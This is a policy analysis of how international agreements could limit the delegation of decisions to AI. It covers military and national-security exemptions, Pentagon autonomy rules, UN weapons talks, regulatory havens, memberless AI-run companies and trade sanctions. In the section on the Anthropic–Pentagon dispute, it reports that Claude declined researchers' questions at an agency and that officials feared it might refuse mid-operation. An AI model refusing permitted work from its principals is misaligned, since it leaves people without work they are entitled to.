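Unlike an ownerless agent, an army has a government that can sign an agreement for it. But governments have usually exempted their armed forces and intelligence services from their general rules on AI. These rules mostly concern the use of AI, although the Council of Europe's convention also covers its development.

### What the scope clauses leave out

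Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so a company that runs a targeting system for an army is exempt, as is the army. The Act will require that people can oversee high-risk systems and intervene, including by stopping them. This requirement will cover software that assesses claims for public benefits, but not a military air-defence system.

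An army's own use of an AI system is exempt even if the system was made for civilians or also has a civil use, although the word "exclusively" seems to keep such systems inside the Act. Under Recital 24, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that sells one system to both armies and police forces must make it comply. Police who borrow a military system must also comply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, legislators left armies out because they considered public international law a more appropriate framework for military AI.

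The Act names no authority to decide what counts as national security, so the agency or contractor makes the first judgment, and a regulator or court would have to challenge it. An EU text on EU Monitor cites the treaty rule that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, that a state can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. Software that looks for terrorism suspects in a crowd, for example, could fall under either.

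The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to retirement but does not expressly regulate markets, so it would hardly affect the supermarket chain's purchasing. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The article excludes national defence altogether, in line with the organisation's statute (European Commission, 2025). It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

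"Related to" is much looser than "exclusively". If one system serves both a welfare office and an intelligence service, the convention covers the welfare office's activities, but a party could claim that even the design of the shared system relates to national security. Each party makes that judgment for itself. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption". Exempt activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law, but these requirements do not create a general duty to have a person approve what an AI does.

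By contrast, the declaration from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 deals only with armed forces. It uses the phrase "consistent with national security" twice, to qualify requests to share information on national policies and to explore visits to facilities. The phrase is not attached to the principle that AI systems which help with decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". That principle is still weak, because the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate" to the circumstances.

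| Text | What the security wording leaves out | Who decides | System with civil and military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The user first, then possibly a regulator or court | The Act covers civil sale and use but not military use |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence, and activities related to national security | Each party | The convention covers only the civil activities |
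| A Coruña declaration | Information and visits that would compromise security | Each state | No separate rule |

### Refusals at A Coruña

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on 5 February, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign, and neither is among the 45 countries on a later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

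The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. In a true prisoner's dilemma, as in the automation game, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does. But the A Coruña declaration is not binding and leaves each state to judge what involvement is appropriate. Signing it constrains an army very little, so other motives must have played a part. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation. They may have expected a voluntary principle to become binding.

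### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limits the use of AI in the decision where a single breach could do the most harm to everyone.

The statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still detect an apparent attack, assess it and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation.

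Agreement was probably easy because neither government is known to want a machine that launches missiles by itself. But a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to want one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to retaliate if its leaders were killed, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The outcome of the Shenzhen summit, as Bessent described it, would extend human involvement to other military decisions, but the 2024 statement has the advantage that both governments published it.

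### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

The main American rule on delegation in war is an internal Department of Defense policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may act, so a person need not approve each strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits.

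On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No updated version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed rewrite could weaken the checks that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, let operators stop them and resist manipulation. He added that an adversary could trigger an accident with a hastily deployed weapon to make an ally close its bases to American forces.

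Other documents suggest that the Pentagon expects to delegate more to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without telling the public. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current practice, but it also describes possible future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It states that faster warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply is consistent with the doctrine because it covers only current practice.

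On 30 September Hegseth ordered planning for a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The army then issued guidance to speed up delivery of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles. Neither step settles how closely people will supervise these weapons.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

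An international limit would be harder for one government to rewrite. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), they still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Support for a treaty nevertheless grew during 2026. At a session in March, the number of states willing to negotiate from the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

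The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had asked for negotiations the month before. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

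About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can block a text, just as any firm in the automation game could block an agreement that required every firm to join. The willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did over landmines in 1997, but the states most able to build autonomous weapons would probably not join.

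### Anthropic's limits on military use

Where the law sets no firm limit, a supplier can try to set one by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

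On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar contractors from using Claude in its work. Two courts then reached opposite results:

- On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
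- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority traced the order to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

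The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said an operation the department might carry out would breach its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November.

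The dispute suggests that a limit set by one supplier is fragile, because the customer can exclude the supplier and buy from a competitor. Trump's June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A company that insists on human approval therefore risks losing government business. The dispute doesn't prove that the department plans to use fully autonomous weapons, since a military customer could object to a contractor's veto over its operations even if it meant to keep people in charge.

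### Whether an exemption makes a member its own holdout

Suppose several states agree to limit delegation to AI but exempt their armies. Each army may then delegate fully without breaking the agreement. Rival governments can't see whether an army has done so, so they prepare for the possibility and delegate too. On this argument, each member state's own army acts as a holdout.

The American targeting doctrine supports part of this, since it cites adversaries' progress as a reason for full autonomy. But the United States and its rivals have no shared limit that could exempt their armies, so the doctrine can't show that exemptions cause the fear. Even if an agreement did cover an army, rivals would struggle to see what it was doing. An exemption mainly removes the chance of proving a breach, because a leaked plan for autonomous targeting from an exempt army would be embarrassing but lawful.

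Whether rivals must assume the worst depends on what they lose by delegating needlessly. In the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, racing makes no difference to a state whose rival holds back (3 either way) and helps if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Even a tiny chance that the rival's exempt army is racing then makes racing the better choice. But suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, because autonomous weapons sometimes hit the state's own troops. If p is the chance that the rival is secretly racing, holding back is better when

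3(1 − p) > 2.5(1 − p) + p

which is true for any p below one third. Governments that fear their own systems could therefore live with some suspicion.

The damage from an exemption also depends on the type of harm. In a country that spends 3% of its output on defence, a limit that exempts the armed forces could still cover nearly all the work that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose. The exemption matters more for harm that a single breach can cause, because the exempt 3% includes most of the dangerous weapons. The share of spending also understates one cumulative loss, because soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that no longer needs them is free of that check.

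The exempt share could also grow. If a government declared its leading laboratory's research a matter of national security, the exemption would cover the work most likely to produce a decisive lead. The AI Act's exemption already covers private companies working for national security purposes, and governments could easily interpret the convention's phrase "related to" broadly.

### The case for exempting armies

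Defenders of exemptions argue that major powers would otherwise refuse to sign. The Council of Europe's convention offers some support for this. The United States and Israel, which helped negotiate it as observers, signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, as did Britain. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the convention's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". But those states might have signed without the exemptions, and a signature alone does not bind a state to a treaty's terms. The refusals at A Coruña also show that soft wording doesn't guarantee signatures. The EU had a separate legal reason for its exemption, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

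Defenders can also point out that armies already have rules on human responsibility. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that American commanders and operators must use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An officer who could face a court martial has more reason to be careful than a supermarket buyer. But a battery commander who sets firing rules and leaves the software to apply them has still delegated the decision to fire. The commander may be fully responsible for what the software hits without having approved each shot. Rivals also have little reason to rely on rules that one government can rewrite in 90 days, or on doctrine that it can change in secret.

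A narrower exemption might meet some of these concerns. Like the A Coruña text, an agreement could let states withhold military information without releasing their armies from the duty to keep people in charge. It could also exempt particular functions instead of whole institutions. Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts certain weapons from senior review if they defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. Armies could then respond to incoming missiles as fast as they need to, and the limit would still apply when they choose targets for an attack. Without inspections of military sites, however, members would have to take much of each other's compliance on trust.

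## Comparative evidence on jurisdictions with looser rules

A haven offers its loose rules to anyone, while an exemption for the army helps only the government that keeps it. Suppose a member state forbids a supermarket chain to let AI place orders unattended. The chain could set up a purchasing subsidiary on an island that has no such rule and have it send the orders back, while the shops and customers stay where they are. Nobody seems to have documented a haven for this kind of AI use yet, so the evidence comes mostly from havens for pollution, profits, data and company registrations.

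### What a haven earns and what it needs

Small jurisdictions gain the most from loose rules because they have little to lose at home. Suppose an island's own firms earn $10 million a year in taxable profit. If the island cuts its tax rate from 25% to 5%, it loses $2 million from them, but it gains $50 million if the cut attracts $1 billion of foreign profit. An island that allowed more AI delegation than an agreement permits would have a similar advantage, because most of the people whose work its customers automated would live elsewhere. The agreement's members could pay the island more than it earned from this business to adopt their limit, but a neighbouring island could then take over the business.

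Registration fees also bring in more per resident in a small jurisdiction. Delaware, with about a million residents, collects roughly $2 billion a year from company registrations. If a million AI-run companies each paid a haven $300 a year, an island of 100,000 people would receive $3,000 per resident, while Argentina would receive about $6. A larger country would have more to gain from data centres. A data centre that drew a gigawatt all year would buy about $440 million of electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, though much of that would cover the cost of generating the power.

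A haven that sells registrations needs little more than a registry and courts that foreigners trust. One that sells computing also needs electricity and chips. Both need customers in other countries, and those countries can decide what their residents may buy.

### How much activity moves

Strict pollution rules push a small amount of production abroad. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna studied American multinationals under the Clean Air Act, which imposed tighter rules on some counties than on others. The rules led the affected firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. For a firm with a fifth of its output abroad, the 9% increase equals less than 2% of its total output. The firms showed no particular preference for developing countries, where rules are often looser.

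Profits move much more easily than factories. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. Other methods give lower figures. The estimates for profits and factories measure different things, but the large difference makes sense because a company can move profits by changing its contracts, while moving a factory means rebuilding it.

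Delegated decisions are more like profits in this respect, since an order or a loan decision can cross a border in a fraction of a second. But a country can base its rule on the customer's location instead of the computer's. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies if the output of their systems is used in the Union, so a bank could not lawfully avoid the Act by buying loan decisions from the island.

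According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025), companies choose the loosest regime if countries leave foreign services alone, but they face a different rulebook in every market if each country imposes its own rules on those services. The article predicts that groups of like-minded countries will harmonise their rules, but that conflicting interests will also push countries towards isolation. Countries that agreed to limit AI delegation would form one such group, and the larger their combined market, the less a country with looser rules outside the group could offer companies.

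### Where the computers are

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers, which can both train and run models. The United States had about 75% of their computing performance, China 15%, and all other countries combined about 10%. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and other countries have added a good deal of capacity since.

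The Gulf states are the most obvious candidates for a computing haven because they have cheap energy and plenty of capital, but they depend on American chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. By the earlier estimate of 40 agents per 16 older chips, one such allocation could run at least 87,000 agents, almost three times as many as Anthropic's busiest platform. If the United States joined an agreement on delegation, it could add a condition about human approval to these licences.

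It is not clear that companies have gone to the Gulf for looser AI rules. A Saudi draft law of April 2025 would let some data centres operate under the law of a foreign customer's country. A supermarket chain whose home country limited AI delegation could not escape those limits by using such a data centre, because its home country's law would apply there.

A place with few laws does not necessarily attract businesses. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began hosting data on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim it is an independent state. It promised customers protection from almost all governments. It had roughly a dozen customers at its peak, many of them gambling sites, and went offline in 2008. James Grimmelmann tells the story in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). The fort relied on the outside world for fuel and network connections, and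 customers who lived in ordinary countries still had to obey the laws there. HavenCo also suffered from poor funding and quarrels with Sealand's ruling family, so its failure doesn't prove that data havens cannot work. Gambling companies did well in Gibraltar and Malta, which offered banks, lawyers and a recognised licence.

### Companies with no human member

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that competition for company registrations would let software control a company without any human. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law where it registers decides who may control it. LoPucki reasons that companies that can choose their law will register where there are the fewest restrictions.

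The legal construction comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, who first proposed it in 2014. It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of company whose owners are called members. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal contract, which commits it to do what a program decides.
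3. The founder transfers the program and any hardware it needs to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The program can then use the company to own property, sign contracts and sue. In a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019), Bayern points out that New York law lets an LLC without members exist for 180 days or another period that its operating agreement sets.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let a company continue once its last member had left, because legislators never intended such a result. Bayern replies that a founder could set up two companies that own each other, so that each has a member, or leave human members in place under voting rules that make it practically impossible for them to change anything. Only one state has to accept the arrangement, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered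 it. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Bayern thinks legislatures could repeal the relevant provisions. LoPucki doubts it, because a state that did so would lose registrations, and founders would register under equivalent rules elsewhere. An existing company could also move by merging into a new one in another state. Since LoPucki wrote, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have created legal forms for organisations that run on blockchain programs, which fits his account of competing states.

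His prediction about disclosure was less accurate. He thought the United States was very unlikely to make companies reveal who really owns them, and cited an estimate that one such bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a similar law in January 2021, but the Treasury undid most of the reform in March 2025 by exempting American companies.

A company without members threatens a limit on delegation less than LoPucki's argument suggests. He acknowledges that governments can seize a foreign company's local assets or require it to follow local rules before trading, and objects mainly that they rarely do. A rule that a person must approve every loan could apply to all lenders in a country, whoever controls them. Punishing a breach would be harder, since the company might have no human director to prosecute and could keep most of its money abroad.

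### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina is the clearest recent example of a jurisdiction offering looser rules. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a company-law bill in May 2026. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) highlights the bill's most striking idea, a category for businesses that AI operates. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* quotes the bill's definition of an "automated company" as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations. Such a company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

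The company would still need a human administrator to oversee it, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. It would also be liable for damage its AI caused. The bill therefore allows only partial delegation, at least on paper. An administrator who read one summary a week might count as overseeing the company, and lawyers doubt that courts could easily show such a person was at fault. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, reports that the academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, a human committee with joint liability and an off switch. Critics complain that the bill specifies none of these.

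No firm appears to have moved to Argentina because of the bill. In July a government representative told CNA that no companies or investment commitments were connected to it, though one lawyer had received more than a dozen inquiries. OpenAI and Sur Energy had announced plans for an Argentine data centre worth up to $25 billion the previous October, before the bill existed. An investor in AI start-ups said founders care most about computing power, chips and energy, and that the bill alone would probably not make Argentina an AI hub. It is too early to judge the bill's effect, because it is not yet known to have become law. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that senators resumed the committee debate in August, and the bill was still in committee in late September.

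### Collecting what a haven gives up

The global minimum tax reaches profits in tax havens without needing the havens' consent. Governments agreed on it in 2021 to limit competition through tax holidays, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* explains. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. If a multinational's subsidiary earns 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%, another 10 in tax is due, leaving aside allowances for staff and equipment. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can.

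The company pays 15 in every case, so the haven gains nothing by charging only 5 and could collect the other 10 itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025.

The United States then obtained an exemption, in a package of 5 January 2026, for groups with an American parent from the rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the package carries out an agreement of June 2025, in which the G7 accepted that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough. Grant Thornton describes the threat of an American retaliatory tax as part of the background to the negotiations. Havens can still charge these groups their own top-up taxes, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026), but a haven that does so may now lose American companies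 to one that doesn't. American law limits the advantage of moving by taxing foreign profits, but it averages them across countries, so high taxes in one place can offset low taxes in another.

Members of a delegation agreement could copy the mechanism. With Falk and Tsoukalas's charge of 0.30 per automated task, the supermarket chain's home country could bill the chain for every task its island subsidiary automated. The tasks would be harder to count than profits, which appear in audited accounts, because no company has to publish how many decisions it made without a person. A charge also makes delegation more expensive without prohibiting it, which would not be enough where a single breach could do grave harm. An exemption like the American one would be a bigger loss here than in taxation, because many leading AI companies have American parent companies.

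### Officials who protect local firms

A haven can also exist inside a member state if local officials do not enforce the national rule. China's experience with pollution offers unusually good evidence of this. Local governments once measured air quality themselves, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. Greenstone, He and colleagues found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (2022) that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% as soon as the central government automated the monitors, and stayed higher. Officials in Xi'an later stuffed cotton into monitors to lower the readings, and a court convicted them.

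Officials also enforced rules selectively. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of water-monitoring stations with factories just downstream, whose waste the stations could not detect. The upstream factories emitted 57% less of a common pollutant and were 24% less productive. Local officials evidently made factories clean up where it improved the readings and spared the others the cost.

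Chinese provinces compete for AI companies too. Anhui supports the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up a cloud-computing industry. We can only guess whether their officials would hide breaches of an agreement on delegation, and officials outside China face the same temptation. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Ireland had given Apple unlawful tax advantages and had to recover €13 billion from Apple.

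Automatic monitors improved China's air data because a sensor can measure particles without an official's help. Human approval can't be measured that way. If national inspectors instead counted the buyers on the supermarket chain's payroll, local officials would have a reason to make the chain keep its buyers, but not to make sure the buyers read the orders.

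## The record of trade measures against states outside a treaty

A haven earns its money from customers in other countries, and those countries can refuse to buy. Some treaties require their members to refuse to buy from non-parties, the states that have not joined or have left. None of these treaties concerns AI, so they offer only an analogy for limits on its training or use. The main case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories.

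### How the Montreal Protocol treats non-parties

The trade rules took effect in stages. The current text from the UN Environment Programme, UNEP's *Article 4*, gives the parties these duties:

- Since 1990, they must refuse imports of the main CFCs and of halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, from non-parties.
- Since 1993, they must also refuse to export these chemicals to non-parties.
- They must refuse listed products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
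- They had until 1994 to decide whether to refuse products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC.
- They must discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not newly subsidise exports that would help a non-party produce them.

A non-party can avoid the trade bans if it reports its data and the parties find that it obeys the limits. A party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

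For a country with no CFC factory, staying out of the Montreal Protocol could be harsher than joining. Such a country lost its CFC imports by 1993, whereas developing countries that joined had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

For an exporter, each new member raised the cost of staying out. Suppose a country earns 100 a year from selling refrigerators around the world, in proportion to the size of each market, and switching to other chemicals would cost it 30 a year. When the parties make up 20% of the world market, staying out costs it 20, so it stays out. At 40%, staying out would cost it 40, so it joins, which closes one more market to the countries still outside. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) calls this an "accelerator factor". The automation game had the opposite incentive, because the gain from leaving grew with the membership.

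### Why nearly every country joined

The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* puts the initial number of ratifications of the Montreal Protocol at 46, including all the major producers. By September 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and the 24 countries outside it had only about 120 million people combined. Ratification became universal in 2009.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules mattered. It was making a growing share of the restricted chemicals it used, 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost far more than the available aid. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. Much of the threat came from a possible ban on products made with CFCs. The parties dropped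 that idea as unworkable a year later, so Korea may have joined to avoid a penalty that nobody could have enforced.

India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's people, would not join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Few developing countries had joined by 1990, even though the trade rules already existed. That year the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. According to the OECD, the fund brought in India and China, and the trade rules then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else, though it thinks the two effects are impossible to separate.

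Joining the Montreal Protocol was also easy. Developing countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999, and between 1986 and 1994 China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled while India's nearly tripled. Substitutes turned out better and cheaper than industry had predicted. A limit on AI delegation would have no obvious equivalent, because replacing an AI that decides alone with a person costs more.

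In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to model ratification as a game in which each country's decision to join can hasten or delay the next. Free riding would delay it, while trade bans on non-members would hasten it. Dates alone can't show which mechanism was at work, since a country might also follow its neighbours' example, so Wagner used simulations to explore different mechanisms. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) modelled global environmental treaties and found that measures can bring full membership sooner if they make joining more attractive as other countries join.

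*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a wider comparison of 647 agreements, also supports trade rules. It finds that agreements with provisions restricting economic activity tend to grow more, through amendments and new members. But governments may include such provisions mainly in the treaties they care about most, which would grow anyway.

### Chemical weapons and dirty money

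The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets its members trade the most dangerous chemicals only with one another. Since April 2000 the same rule has applied to a second list of chemicals, which have some commercial uses. The prospect of this ban helped bring the United States into the treaty. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if their country stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

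The ban has had less effect on governments with security motives for staying out. North Korea and Egypt never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Syria stayed out for years despite the trade ban, then joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, puts pressure on outsiders without a treaty. It assesses each country's laws and how well they work, then places those that fall short on a gray list or a more severe black list. Banks elsewhere treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. In 2000 and 2001 the task force named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, and by October 2006 it had removed them all. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it is gray-listed.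 North Korea, which has little foreign finance to lose, has stayed on the black list since 2011. Countries can also get off a list by passing laws that they then enforce weakly, and they would be even more tempted to do this with a rule that officials must really read what they approve.

### How high a tariff would have to be

Members can also tax a non-party's goods instead of banning them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a club whose members all set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. Without a tariff, he found, stable coalitions of identical countries have only two or three members, much as in the automation game. He then divided the world into 15 regions and tried tariffs from 0 to 10%:

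| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any tested | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% or more | Enough to secure all the possible gain |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

With moderate tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 led to a lower average carbon price than a $50 target did, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A strict limit on AI delegation could likewise achieve less than a mild one.

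The incentives in Nordhaus's model are partly artificial. With a $25 carbon price, a 4% tariff and the other rich countries already inside, the United States gains $44.1 billion a year by joining, but $36.7 billion of that is profit from the tariffs it would charge others. Without that profit, it would gain only $7.4 billion. Nordhaus also assumes that no country retaliates.

Later models are less optimistic about small tariffs. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best club would need a 50% tariff and still leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, all of which produce fossil fuels. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that a climate club could achieve 33–68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. By contrast, *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a surcharge of at most 10%, to stay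 within trade law.

A tariff, like the penalty in the automation game, would deter full delegation only if it cost a holdout more than the holdout gained by delegating. Suppose a country sells a fifth of its output to members and its exporters absorb half of any tariff. Leaving aside lost sales, a 10% tariff would cost it about 1% of its output, and a 50% tariff about 5%. If dropping human approval added 10% to output, neither tariff would persuade the country to join. The countries with the most to gain from delegating would also be the hardest to persuade, just as oil producers stay outside Bourany's club.

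The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest existing measure to a club tariff, but it is milder. It applies to imports of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods from January 2026, and importers start buying certificates in 2027. They pay roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price the foreign producer has paid at home. Foreign governments can therefore keep the revenue by pricing carbon themselves, as tax havens can with the minimum tax.

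In 2025 Turkey passed a law that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both had reasons to act besides the EU's carbon border charge, which is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on other countries' climate policy. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model suggests that the effect will be small, because even ideal border taxes of this kind achieve only 3.4% of the emissions cuts that a worldwide carbon price would. They affect only exported goods, and a producer can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge has also met resistance. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, and that August the EU promised to work on more flexibility for American companies.

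### What members could withhold from an AI holdout

AI chips are the closest parallel to CFCs, because few companies can make them. According to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about countries outside its proposed treaty, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory. MIRI argues that outsiders without many chips could not train leading models in a reasonable time or run the best existing ones at a competitive cost.

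The second half of that claim, about use, is weaker because a purchasing department can manage with a small cluster. Chips also work for years, whereas CFCs leak away and need replacing. If an embargoed country lost 15% of its chips each year while better software doubled the work each remaining chip could do, it could do 1.7 times as much AI work each year as the year before. An embargo would hold it back compared with members that can still buy chips, but its delegation would keep growing.

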